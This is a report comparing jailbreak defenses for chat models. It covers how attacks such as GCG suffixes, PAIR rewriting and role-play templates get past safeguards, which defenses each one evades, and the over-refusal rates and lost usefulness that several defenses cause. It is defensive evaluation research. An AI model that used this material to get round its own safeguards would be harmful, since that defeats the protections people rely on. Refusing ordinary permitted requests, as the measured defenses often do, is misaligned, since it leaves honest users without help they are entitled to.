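# Head-to-head comparisons of jailbreak defenses: safety gained and usefulness lost

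## Jailbreaks, the kinds of defense, and what a fair comparison needs

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama to refuse certain requests, for instance for malware or a blackmail letter. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to give help its rules forbid. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, but programs now generate many new ones. Researchers have developed many defenses in response. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who searched the literature up to August 2026, classified 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defenses. Many of these defenses also make the model less useful to people whose requests are allowed. A head-to-head comparison puts several defenses through the same test and measures how much safety each one adds and how much usefulness it takes away.

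### What counts as a jailbreak

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark, put the definition into symbols. Given a harmful goal G, the attacker looks for a prompt P such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

LLM is the target, the language model that one side attacks and the other defends, and LLM(P) is its answer to the prompt P. The judge decides whether that answer fulfils the goal G. It can be a person, a list of keywords or, most often now, another language model. The judge ignores P because the attack may have changed the wording so much that the prompt no longer shows what the attacker wanted, as *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026; short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) explains. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which an attack gets a harmful answer past the defenses.

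Judges make mistakes, and some make many. Chao and colleagues tested six on 300 pairs of prompts and answers, treating the majority vote of three experts as correct. A simple keyword rule agreed with the experts on 56 percent of the examples and wrongly counted 64 percent of the harmless ones as jailbreaks. The best judge, Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt, agreed with the experts on 91 percent. Even the experts agreed with one another on only about 95 percent.

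Attack success rate does not measure how a defense affects honest users. A program that answers every input with "Sorry, I cannot assist with that" has an attack success rate of zero against every possible attack, but it is useless. Two of the 16 defenses that Mia and colleagues tested reduced attack success to zero on 200 harmful prompts, but they also rejected all 250 of the accompanying harmless prompts. A table that lists only attack success would put both at the top.

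Chao and colleagues paired each of their 100 harmful goals with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, they paired a request for a business model for a fake charity that enriches its founder with a request for a description of businesses that have misused charitable donations. A defense that only reacts to suspicious words will block both requests.

### One request on its way through the system

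Suppose the fake-charity request, disguised by a jailbreak, is sent to a company's chatbot. An input filter may check the request before it reaches the model and either block it or let it through. The system may also use input perturbation, which means making several altered copies of the request and testing them. A prompt-based defense adds safety text or examples to the model's input. The model may also have a fine-tuning defense, which is extra training against jailbreaks, done months earlier, that changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). While the model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, another defense can monitor its internal states or change which token comes next. Finally, an output filter can check the finished answer and replace it with a refusal.

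*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters, adds a condition to the definition of a jailbreak for systems that use a filter. The attack succeeds only if the filter allows the exchange and the judge finds the answer harmful. An honest user with a question about charity fraud has to pass the same checks as an attacker, so each added check is another chance of a wrong refusal.

### How the recurring methods work

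The oldest prompt-based defense in regular use is Self-Reminder, which Xie, Yi and colleagues introduced in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (2023). It places the user's query between two reminders. The first begins "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content", and the second repeats the message. Self-Reminder cut attack success from 67 to 19 percent on ChatGPT, but only from 87 to 70 percent on Vicuna, an open model whose developers had not emphasized safety training. To explain the difference, Xie and colleagues argue that a reminder can only call up values the model has already learned in training.

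In-context defense, or ICD, shows the model how to refuse instead of telling it to. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, place one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, ahead of the user's query. They also offer a theory of why so few examples might do. They treat the model's answers as a mixture, P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S, in which P_H is a harmful distribution of answers, P_S a safe one, and λ the weight of the harmful part. Suppose that a refusal is always more than e^Δ times as probable under P_S as under P_H. Then k refusal examples bring the expected harm of the next answer to within ε of the safe distribution's once

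k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)).

Each example shifts weight toward the safe part by a constant factor, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision wanted. The proof assumes that neither distribution changes with the text before the question. That is a strong assumption about a model under attack, so the result is better read as an explanation of how ICD can work than as a guarantee.

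Goal prioritization is based on the idea that jailbreaks exploit a conflict between being helpful and being safe, and that training doesn't teach the model which comes first. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, state in the prompt that safety comes first and add two worked examples, a harmless query that gets an answer and a harmful one that gets a refusal. Before replying, the model writes a short internal note, which the operator can hide, on whether the query is safe. A training version of the defense pairs each harmful query with both instructions, safety first and helpfulness first, and with the matching response to each, so that the model learns to follow whichever priority is stated.

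Other prompt-based defenses use wording found by automated search. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) and Defensive Prompt Patch (DPP) search in advance for a string of text that makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, then append that same string to every request, which adds a few tokens.

The perplexity filter is the simplest kind of filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model, and the filter blocks any request that scores above a threshold. Wang and colleagues point out that it catches attacks that append an unreadable, computer-optimized suffix, of which GCG is the best known, but has little basis for detecting jailbreaks written in fluent prose.

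Guard models classify text by its meaning. Prompt Guard, from Meta, is a small classifier that labels a request malicious or not. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested a version with 86 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the other guard models here. Llama Guard, also from Meta, is a language model fine-tuned to decide whether a text is unsafe and, if so, which hazard category it falls into. It can take a request and its answer together. WildGuard classifies three things at once: whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before its verdict, which makes the decision easier to inspect but slower. All of these models except Prompt Guard can filter outputs as well as inputs.

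SmoothLLM and erase-and-check both rely on the fact that many jailbreaks stop working when the prompt is changed slightly. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the request, randomly changes characters in each, and sends them all to the target model, which multiplies the calls to that model. It then takes a vote on whether the answers are refusals. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the request in many different ways and runs a safety classifier on every shortened version, which multiplies the calls to the classifier. The system refuses if the classifier flags any of them.

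SafeDecoding works during generation. A second, safety-trained "expert" model influences the choice of tokens, making the opening of a refusal more probable than under the target model alone. The method needs access to the target model's token probabilities, which customers of commercial services often don't have.

Self-evaluation is the easiest output filter to set up. The system prompts a language model, often the target model itself, to judge whether the target's answer is harmful.

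Circuit breakers are a fine-tuning defense that trains the target model so that internal states associated with harmful output no longer lead to it. When such a state arises, generation breaks down, regardless of the prompt's wording. Other fine-tuning defenses train the model directly on attacks, such as R2D2, the adversarial training method released with the HarmBench benchmark.

### Where the surveys disagree about sorting

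Papers often classify the same defense differently. SmoothLLM changes the input but bases its decision on the outputs. Luo and Han class it as input modification, Xu and colleagues as an output filter, and Wang and colleagues as a method that acts after generation. Mia and colleagues put it in a broad group called input filtering and transformation, along with erase-and-check, Self-Reminder and ICD. Xu and colleagues separate two of these, classing erase-and-check as an input filter and Self-Reminder as a system prompt defense. Xu and colleagues class circuit breakers as fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues class them as a guardrail inside the model, because the training happens beforehand but the effect appears at run time.

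The labels matter when a study reports how well "input-side defenses" worked, because an average over Mia and colleagues' group combines defenses as different as a sentence of advice and a classifier that can block the request. From here on, this report groups defenses by what the defender adds or changes.

| Family | What the defender adds or changes | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based defense | Safety text or examples in the model's input | Self-Reminder, ICD, goal prioritization (prompt version), RPO, DPP |
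| Input filter | A separate check on the request | Perplexity filter, Prompt Guard, Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner |
| Input perturbation | Altered copies of the request | SmoothLLM, erase-and-check |
| Control of decoding or internal states | The process of generation | SafeDecoding |
| Output filter | A separate check on the answer | Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner, self-evaluation |
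| Fine-tuning defense | The target model's weights | Circuit breakers, R2D2, goal prioritization (training version) |

Everything except the last row is an inference-time defense, one that leaves the target model's training alone.

### Why results from separate papers do not line up

Nearly every paper that introduces a defense reports that it works, but ranking defenses by figures from different papers is unreliable. Self-Reminder is an example. Two of the papers above tested it on ChatGPT, and undefended ChatGPT looked about equally vulnerable in both.

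Xie and colleagues tested Self-Reminder with 58 jailbreak prompts and 10 malicious instructions, and found that it cut the attack success rate from 67 to 19 percent. Zhang and colleagues tested Self-Reminder with 50 jailbreak prompts, 20 harmful questions, a later version of ChatGPT and an automatic judge of their own choosing, and found that it cut the rate from 66 to 28 percent. Their own method, goal prioritization, cut it to 3.6 percent. Comparing the figures from the papers that introduced each defense gives a gap of 16 points, but the gap was more than 24 points in the one test that included both.

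The results on usefulness differ even more. Xie and colleagues checked for side effects on GLUE, a set of short language tasks with fixed answers, and found similar performance with and without the reminder. Zhang and colleagues scored open-ended answers on the AlpacaEval test. With the reminder, ChatGPT's score fell only from 97 to 95, but Llama-2-7B-Chat's fell from 88 to 75. Both findings can be right, because a reminder to be responsible may leave a model able to label a film review as positive while making its longer answers more hedged and less helpful.

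Papers sometimes use the same name for different versions of a defense. The original Self-Reminder puts text before and after the query. *Defensive Prompt Patch* (2024) prints a version for its comparison that has only the closing sentence. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) draws a prefix at random from a set of rewordings. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses a different method, in which the model writes feedback on its last response and carries it into later prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) keeps the original instruction to be a responsible ChatGPT, even though it gives it to a diffusion language model, which is a quite different kind of system. ICD also varies. The original version used one or two examples, while Luo and Han used ten.

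### What one protocol has to hold fixed

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared if they estimate comparable quantities and each estimate is accurate. Their examples are mostly comparisons of attacks, but the reasoning also applies to defenses. Combined with the fairness rules Luo and Han adopted for their own experiment, it gives a fairly concrete list of requirements for a fair comparison.

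- The target model, including its exact version, system prompt and sampling settings. Llama-2 originally came with a recommended safety prompt, which Meta later withdrew. A study that leaves it in has given its "undefended" model a prompt-based defense already, and any further one will seem to add little.

- The attacker's knowledge and number of tries. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak whatever, to Vicuna. With 5 tries per goal, 58 percent of the goals succeeded at least once; with 80 tries, 98 percent did. A defense tested at 5 tries and another tested at 80 have faced different opponents.

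- The rule for counting a success. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that credited its own attack with 89 percent and a rival with 31. The first figure came from the best of 392 answers per goal, the second from a single answer. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will succeed at least once in 392 tries with a probability of 98 percent.

- The harmful goals, which also have to be harmful. One widely used set of 160 includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. An ordinary helpful answer to that counts as a jailbreak, and a defense that refuses it earns credit for safety when it has only been unhelpful.

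- The judge, along with a check that it errs equally often on each defended system. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both really give in to half of the attacks, and a judge that is right 80 percent of the time on each. If the judge catches 76 percent of the harmful answers from the first and wrongly flags 16 percent of the safe ones, the measured rate is 46 percent. If for the second those figures are 90 and 30 percent, it is 60. Defenses change how answers read (Xie and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT explained itself more under Self-Reminder), so a shift of this kind is a live possibility whenever one judge scores several of them.

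- The harmless requests, and the measure of how well the system serves them. Each defense has to face them in the same configuration in which it faced the attacks. Otherwise a filter can run at a strict threshold for the safety figure and a lenient one for the utility figure.

- The text and settings of each defense, published in full, for the reasons that the many Self-Reminders make plain.

A fair comparison also needs a large enough test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from the statistics of model testing that small evaluations give wide confidence intervals. With 100 goals, as in JailbreakBench, a measured attack success rate of 10 percent could reflect a true rate between about 6 and 17 percent. Defenses that score a few points apart on such a test are effectively tied.

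Attacks are the one part of a comparison that is hard to hold constant. Luo and Han used the same attacks for every defense, chosen in advance by how well they worked on undefended models. They concede that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular defense, but argue that choosing attacks separately for each defense could look like cherry-picking and that running every attack against every defense would cost too much. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, standardizes the evaluation of defenses but lets the attacks adapt, because prompts prepared against an undefended model give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve. Such a test holds the attacker's access and effort constant while the prompts differ from one defense to the next. When Zhang and colleagues tested goal prioritization on ChatGPT with an adaptive attack of their own design, attack success rose from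 3.6 to 7.8 percent. That is still low, but researchers are seldom the most determined attackers of their own defense.

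## How safety and utility are measured and traded off

Researchers calculate the attack success rate (ASR) in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same set of answers. In the invented log below, an attacker tries each of two jailbreak wordings three times on each of four harmful goals.

| Goal | First wording, tries 1 to 3 | Second wording, tries 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful, safe, safe | safe, safe, safe |
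| 2 | safe, safe, harmful | safe, safe, safe |
| 3 | safe, safe, safe | safe, harmful, safe |
| 4 | safe, safe, safe | safe, safe, safe |

Let I equal 1 when a try gets a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. There are D goals (indexed by d), V wordings, which papers call variants (indexed by v), and N tries of each (indexed by n). Luo and Han collect the common formulas and add one of their own, the fixed query budget. "Max" means that a goal counts once if any try succeeds.

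| Measure | Formula | Tries counted in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over attempts | Σ_d Σ_n I / (D × N) | All three of the first wording | 2/12 = 17% |
| Success in any of N attempts | Σ_d max_n I / D | All three of the first wording | 2/4 = 50% |
| Success by any variant | Σ_d max_v I / D | Try 1 of each wording | 1/4 = 25% |
| Success within a fixed query budget | Σ_d max_{n,v} I / D, with N × V = budget | All six | 3/4 = 75% |

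The fixed budget prevents an attack with many variants from getting more chances than an attack with one. With a budget of 15 queries per goal, an attack with five variants gets three tries of each, and an attack with one variant gets 15 tries.

The gap between success per try and success per goal is just as wide in real logs. In Luo and Han's test of plain requests on Vicuna, 32 percent of single tries succeeded, but 83 percent of the goals succeeded at least once in 15 tries. If every goal had the same 32 percent chance on each try, more than 99 percent would have succeeded at least once. Some goals are evidently much harder than others, and an average over attempts hides this difference.

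Whether a comparison uses the average success rate or the any-of-N rate can also decide which defense looks better. If each try against an undefended model has a 40 percent chance of success, two different defenses can both bring the average down to 20 percent. A selective defense fully protects half of the goals and leaves the rest unprotected, while a uniform defense halves the chance of success on every goal. But an attacker with 15 tries per goal succeeds on about 50 percent of goals under the selective defense and 96 percent under the uniform one. The average is the better guide if the operator bans accounts after an attempt or two, but the any-of-N rate is closer to what attackers will achieve if they can retry freely.

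### Relative reduction and the pass guardrail rate

To summarize a defense's effect on several attacks, Luo and Han average the relative reduction in ASR:

average reduction = (1/A) Σ_a (ASR_a − ASR′_a) / ASR_a,

where A is the number of attacks, and ASR_a and ASR′_a are the success rates of attack a before and after the defense. The formula gives a weak attack as much influence as a strong one. Suppose a defense cuts one attack from 80 to 40 percent and another from 4 percent to zero. The relative reductions are 50 and 100 percent, so the defense scores 75. Yet the mean ASR has fallen only from 42 to 20 percent, a reduction of 52 percent, and the strong attack still works two times in five. On a model that already resists most attacks the measure also becomes jumpy: with 100 goals, going from two successes to one counts as a 50 percent reduction.

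Filters have a measure of their own. The pass guardrail rate (PGR) is the share of attack prompts that the filter lets through, whatever the target model then does with them. For an input filter,

ASR = PGR × (share of the prompts let through that get a harmful answer).

ASR and PGR can differ widely. Wang and colleagues ran nine attacks against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and with no filter the attacks succeeded 23.7 percent of the time on average. With a perplexity filter in front of the model, the average ASR was 23.9 percent, which could look like a decent result in a table that omitted the undefended model. The PGR was 95.8 percent, so the filter blocked almost nothing, and the model's own safety training stopped nearly all the attacks that failed.

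PGR can also mislead in comparisons of input filters with output filters, because it measures something different for each. For output filters, Wang and colleagues count only the harmful answers that the filter misses, so PGR and ASR are identical in their results. Llama Guard had a PGR of 70.4 percent as an input filter and 22.5 percent as an output filter, but its ASR was almost the same in both positions, at 22.7 and 22.5 percent.

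### Measuring what honest users lose

The most direct measure of lost usefulness is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defended system refuses. For a filter alone, this is the false positive rate. Researchers usually calculate it on prompts that look dangerous but aren't, since an overcautious defense is most likely to make mistakes on these. XSTest has 250 such prompts, JailbreakBench has 100 harmless requests matched to its harmful ones, and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts, from which studies generally take a sample or a harder subset. It is debatable whether a system should answer some of these prompts. When Luo and Han examined their own defenses' refusals on XSTest, they found extreme cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card details, that few people would mind a system refusing.

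A defense can refuse a larger share of everyday requests than of tricky but harmless prompts like those in XSTest. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defenses on six open models. With a perplexity filter, the models fully refused 12 to 20 percent of the XSTest prompts, but 43 to 45 percent of ordinary requests from Open Assistant, a collection of real users' queries. Without a defense, they refused under 3 percent of the ordinary requests. With the filter, the refusal rate on ordinary requests hardly varied among the six models, which suggests that the filter blocked much the same requests regardless of the model.

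Refusal rates also average over prompts, so they hide erratic behavior. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that the usual measures do not compare accepted and rejected paraphrases of the same request. Two systems could each refuse 10 percent of harmless prompts, one by refusing every question about locks and the other by refusing one phrasing in ten of every question. Users could learn to work around the first system, but the second would seem arbitrary, and attackers could benefit from rewording their requests.

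Even a perfect over-refusal score leaves open whether the answers are any good. AlpacaEval addresses this with 805 ordinary instructions. A judge model compares each answer with a reference model's answer and picks the better one, and the score is the share of comparisons won. Because answer length can sway the judge, the current version corrects for it:

win rate = 100 × E_x[σ(Q + 0 + D_x)].

Here Q is the difference in quality between the two models, D_x reflects the difficulty of instruction x, the logistic function σ turns the sum into a probability, and E_x averages over the instructions. The zero replaces the length term, because the method first estimates how much length affects the judge and then removes that effect.

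The meaning of a win rate depends on the reference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses the same model without the intervention, so any score below 50 percent is a loss of quality. Luo and Han instead compare both the defended and the undefended model with a common reference and report the relative change between the two scores. They set no maximum acceptable loss because AlpacaEval measures relative quality and they thought a fixed threshold would be hard to justify. AlpacaEval's main limitation is that its everyday instructions seldom involve sensitive material, so a defense can score well and still refuse to answer a nurse asking about overdoses.

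Tests of task accuracy have the advantage that each question has a known right answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version, and GSM8K is a set of math word problems. The choice of test matters because a defense can damage one ability and leave another intact. In experiments by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Self-Reminder did not reduce Llama-3.1-8B's ability to follow verifiable instructions, such as formatting rules (76 percent against 75), but its GSM8K score fell from 81 to 48. On Mistral-7B, the same reminder lowered the GSM8K score by one point. Llama Guard did not harm math performance on either model, but on Llama it cut accuracy on MMLU-Pro's law questions from 31 to 9 percent. Several other defenses also scored 9 percent in law, which is about the rate expected from random guessing among ten options. Part of the drop may therefore come from refusals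 or unreadable answers rather than a loss of legal knowledge.

Reporting refusals and accuracy side by side, as *SecurityLingua* (2025) does, helps distinguish excessive caution from other faults. In its tests, SmoothLLM lowered accuracy from 69.7 to 58.0 percent. The paper suggests that SmoothLLM's random changes may have altered the meaning of some copies of the question, a problem that making the model less quick to refuse would not fix.

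Exam scores can also miss a loss of usefulness that users would notice at once. The perplexity filter that refused more than two-fifths of ordinary requests did not change scores on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro, probably because exam questions are cleanly written and real messages often are not. Zhang, Chen and colleagues recommend such filters as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, citing their small effect on capability and cost. But the paper's own refusal figures are a strong reason to reject that advice, at least at the threshold it used.

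Another defense, activation steering, adds a direction to the model's internal state as it processes each token, h ← h + αv, where h is the state, v is a direction associated with refusal and α is the strength. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) compared it with the paper's own method, which trains small add-ons to a model on synthetic stories and advice that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of principles for its models, and subtracts what the same add-ons learn from neutral texts. On the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, both methods raised refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest and the hard part of OR-Bench by 10 to 18 percentage points. MMLU and GSM8K scores barely changed, so reporting only those scores would have made both defenses appear to reduce usefulness very little. The adapters did lower scores in coding and the use of software tools, so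 some task tests do detect a loss of usefulness.

Usefulness can also be measured by hedging rate, the share of harmless answers with unnecessary disclaimers. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported that steering raises this rate while leaving MMLU scores intact, but Mitra added a note in November 2026 saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. Steering does sometimes lower MMLU scores. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, one method for making Llama-3.3-70B more honest lowered its MMLU score by 16 points, because neutral text fell on the wrong side of the method's decision boundary and the method steered that too. A more selective method kept the score within about 3 points of the unsteered model's.

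Hedging shows up in the last kind of measure, judged answer quality. In MT-Bench, for instance, a judge model scores each answer. The score can reflect faults that a refusal count or an exam would miss, such as vagueness or unnecessary warnings. But a developer can't tell from a lower score which fault caused it, and the judge model's own biases and errors also affect the score.

### Dominance, the Pareto front and composite scores

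With one measure of safety and one of utility, some comparisons settle themselves. A defense dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Take three invented defenses:

| Defense | ASR | Over-refusal rate | Score, 30% weight on safety | Score, 50% | Score, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 15% | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| Y | 20% | 3% | 91.9 | 88.5 | 85.1 |
| Z | 25% | 6% | 88.3 | 84.5 | 80.7 |

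Y dominates Z because it stops more attacks and refuses fewer harmless requests. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, because X is safer but Y is more useful. X and Y form the Pareto front, the set of defenses that no other tested defense dominates. An operator who cares only about these two measures can discard Z, but has to decide how much over-refusal to accept for a lower ASR before choosing between X and Y.

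A composite score makes that decision inside the formula. The scores in the table are

w × (100 − ASR) + (1 − w) × (100 − over-refusal rate),

where w is the weight on safety. Y wins at equal weights and X wins when safety counts for 70 percent, although nothing about the defenses has changed. At 30 percent, Z even finishes ahead of X, despite being the only one of the three that another defense dominates. A dominated defense can never come first under positive weights, but it can outrank a defense on the front.

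Some composites first rescale each measure so that the best defense in the table gets 100 and the worst gets 0, which makes the ranking depend on which defenses are included. With rescaling and equal weights, Y beats X by 67 to 50. Suppose the table also included a fourth defense with an ASR of 20 percent that refuses 60 percent of harmless requests. Nobody would use it, but it would stretch the utility scale so far that the gap between X and Y on that measure would nearly vanish, and X would win by 89 to 67.

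Dominance requires no weights, but it depends on the choice of measures. On GPT-5.4-mini, Luo and Han tested a pair of input filters that reduced ASR by 90 percent on average, and a larger combination of filters and Self-Reminder that reduced it by 100 percent. If utility is measured by AlpacaEval, the larger combination dominates, because the win rate rose by 1.4 percent with it and fell by 6.3 percent with the pair. If utility is measured by XSTest, neither dominates and both belong on the Pareto front, because the larger combination refused 7.6 percent of the harmless prompts and the pair refused only 1.2 percent.

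Many defenses also have an adjustable setting, such as a filter's threshold, so a single pair of safety and utility figures describes only one setting. Lowet and Kurzeja varied the strength α of their adapters and of refusal steering, and plotted each as a curve of attacks resisted against harmless requests answered. System prompts have no such setting and appear as single points. Against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, one type of adapter dominated refusal steering at every strength they tested. Another type resisted these attacks better than steering only at its standard strength or above, where it also refused more harmless requests. A study that tested each defense at one arbitrary strength could therefore have ranked this second type either above or below steering.

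### How many honest requests to block per attack stopped

The false positive rate is a percentage of harmless requests and the ASR is a percentage of attacks, and these groups are very different in size. Suppose a hypothetical service receives one million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and 40 of the attacks succeed without a filter. A filter that lowers the ASR by 30 points would prevent 30 of those successes, but with a false positive rate of 1 percent it would also block about 10,000 harmless requests.

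| | No filter | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Attacks that succeed | 40 | 10 | 5 |
| Honest requests blocked | 0 | 9,999 | 39,996 |

Filter A stops 30 attacks that would have worked and blocks 9,999 harmless requests, or about 333 for each attack stopped. Filter B stops five more attacks than A but blocks 29,997 more harmless requests, or about 6,000 for each additional attack stopped. B's overall average, about 1,140 per attack stopped, greatly understates how many harmless requests it blocks to stop each of those five.

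In general, if π is the share of requests that are attacks, FPR the false positive rate, and ASR₀ and ASR₁ the success rates without and with the filter, then

honest requests blocked per attack stopped = (1 − π) × FPR / (π × (ASR₀ − ASR₁)).

When attacks are rare, the result depends mostly on π, the share of requests that are attacks. If one request in a hundred were an attack instead of one in ten thousand, filter A would block only 3.3 honest requests per attack stopped, and filter B would block about 59 more honest requests for each further attack it stopped. The same filter can therefore be worth using on a site that draws many attackers but block too many honest requests in an office assistant.

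The formula treats all attacks as equally harmful and all blocked requests as equal losses, but operators can weight them differently. Irritating six thousand users may be acceptable if it withholds one usable set of instructions for a biological weapon, but absurd if it only suppresses an insult. Honest users can often rephrase and try again, which makes a false positive less harmful, but attackers can do so too.

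To apply the formula, an operator needs the false positive rate on the service's own traffic. The standard test sets are a poor source for it because they are small and their prompts are deliberately unrepresentative. The perplexity filter's results on Open Assistant show that these sets can understate the rate on ordinary requests. A filter that blocks none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts could still have a true rate of up to about 1.2 percent on similar prompts (at 95 percent confidence), and with 100 prompts the limit is about 3 percent. On a million requests, a rate of 1.2 percent means about 12,000 wrongly blocked, more than filter A blocks. A random sample of 10,000 ordinary requests would be large enough to tell filter A from filter B, since a measured rate of 1 percent would put the true rate between about 0.8 and 1.2 percent.

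## Public leaderboards: JailbreakBench, HarmBench and their successors

By early 2024 researchers were testing jailbreaks in so many ways that their results were hard to compare. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different set-ups in papers on automated attacks. They also found that one neglected setting, the number of tokens a model may generate before its answer is judged, could change the attack success rate by up to 30 percent. Their benchmark and JailbreakBench, which appeared the same year, were attempts to standardize such choices.

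HarmBench and JailbreakBench use different goals and judges, and HarmBench lets the model write up to 512 tokens while JailbreakBench allows 150. GCG, the suffix attack, succeeded on 32.5 percent of goals against Llama-2-7B-Chat in HarmBench and on 3 percent in JailbreakBench. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, succeeded less often in HarmBench, with 47.5 percent against Vicuna-13B compared with 69 percent in JailbreakBench. Readers can compare entries within each benchmark, but they can't compare results across the two.

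### JailbreakBench and its five defenses

JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful goals in ten categories, such as malware, fraud and disinformation, drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wrote 55 of the goals and took the rest from older collections. They ran four attacks against Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, a popular hand-written role-play template, and a method that combines a hand-written template with an automated random search. Other researchers can submit new attacks and defenses, and the public website lists each result with the prompts that produced it.

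Three of the five defenses are already familiar: SmoothLLM, the perplexity filter and erase-and-check. The remaining two are very simple. One gives each word in the request a 5 percent chance of being replaced with a synonym, and the other deletes every word that isn't in an English word list.

Chao and colleagues tested the defenses by replaying the prompts that each attack had found against an undefended model on the same model with the defense in place. They point out that this is about the easiest test of a defense, because the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense. The table gives attack success rates for all four attacks on Vicuna and for the random-search attack on two other models.

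| Attack and model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-check | Synonyms | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Vicuna | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% | 11% | 18% |
| PAIR, Vicuna | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% | 22% | 61% |
| Role-play template, Vicuna | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% | 17% | 89% |
| Random search, Vicuna | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% | 2% | 91% |
| Random search, Llama-2 | 90% | 0% | 73% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
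| Random search, GPT-4 | 78% | 56% | 70% | 10% | 5% | 46% |

The perplexity filter stops nearly all GCG attacks on Vicuna but has no effect on PAIR, whose prompts are fluent prose. A paper that tested the filter only on GCG could have reported it as highly effective.

Erase-and-check has the best average on Vicuna, cutting the success rate over the four attacks from 82 percent to about 11. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the erasing, because Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard as the classifier inside the method and the table has no column for Llama Guard alone. They let the method erase up to 20 tokens, which hardly changes the long role-play template, so Llama Guard may have recognized the template without any erasing.

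SmoothLLM's results depend on the model it protects. It stops every random-search prompt on Llama-2 but fewer than a quarter of those that worked on Vicuna. A likely reason is that its random changes to the prompt damage the attack but leave a fairly plain harmful request, which Llama-2 refuses more often than Vicuna because its safety training is stronger. If so, a ranking of defenses made on one model may not hold on another.

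The oddest results are for synonym substitution. Swapping one word in twenty lowers the average attack success rate on Vicuna to 13 percent, nearly as low as erase-and-check, and Chao and colleagues call the defense surprisingly effective. It would be a mistake to deploy random synonym substitution on the basis of this result.

 

The test prompts came from attacks on models without the substitution, and many such prompts stop working after almost any change.

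Results on commercial models can be unstable. In figures not included in the table, GCG prompts succeeded on 4 percent of goals against plain GPT-4 and on 15 percent against GPT-4 with synonym substitution. The defense probably didn't help the attacker. Chao and colleagues report that GCG's success on the GPT models dropped after they released the prompts, probably because of safety patches, so the two figures may have been measured at different times.

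### A refusal check with a generous limit

To measure usefulness, Chao and colleagues sent the 100 matched harmless requests to Vicuna and Llama-2, with and without the defenses, and used Llama-3-8B to count the refusals. Without a defense, Vicuna refused 9 percent of the requests and Llama-2 refused more than 60 percent. The defenses changed these rates little.

The result is only partly reassuring because the check is limited. Chao and colleagues call it a "simple sanity check" for overly conservative systems and say it can't replace fuller tests such as MMLU or MT-Bench. The leaderboard flags an entry when it refuses more than 90 percent of the harmless requests. That rule would catch the two defenses in Mia and colleagues' study that rejected everything, but it would miss a defense that raised Vicuna's refusals of harmless requests from 9 percent to 89 percent.

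The check would also miss any harm that the word-list defense does by stripping names, code and misspellings out of honest questions.

Llama-2's 60 percent is hard to interpret because JailbreakBench ran the model with the safety prompt that Meta first recommended. That prompt tells the model to be as helpful as possible "while being safe" and lists the kinds of content to avoid, while Vicuna's prompt only describes a helpful and polite assistant. JailbreakBench reports no results for Llama-2 without the safety prompt. The prompt may explain part of the model's resistance to PAIR and GCG, part of its refusals, or very little of either.

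### HarmBench compares trained models

HarmBench is much larger, with 510 harmful tasks, 18 attacks and 33 models. Four hundred of the tasks are text only and 110 come with an image. A hundred of the text tasks supply background material, such as a profile of a voter to whom the model has to write a misleading email. Mazeika and colleagues wanted tasks for which a language model would give real help. In a small trial, one of them searched Google for solutions to 20 tasks from each collection tested, spending up to ten minutes on each task. The searches found solutions to half of the tasks from AdvBench, an older and widely used set, and to none of the HarmBench tasks with background material.

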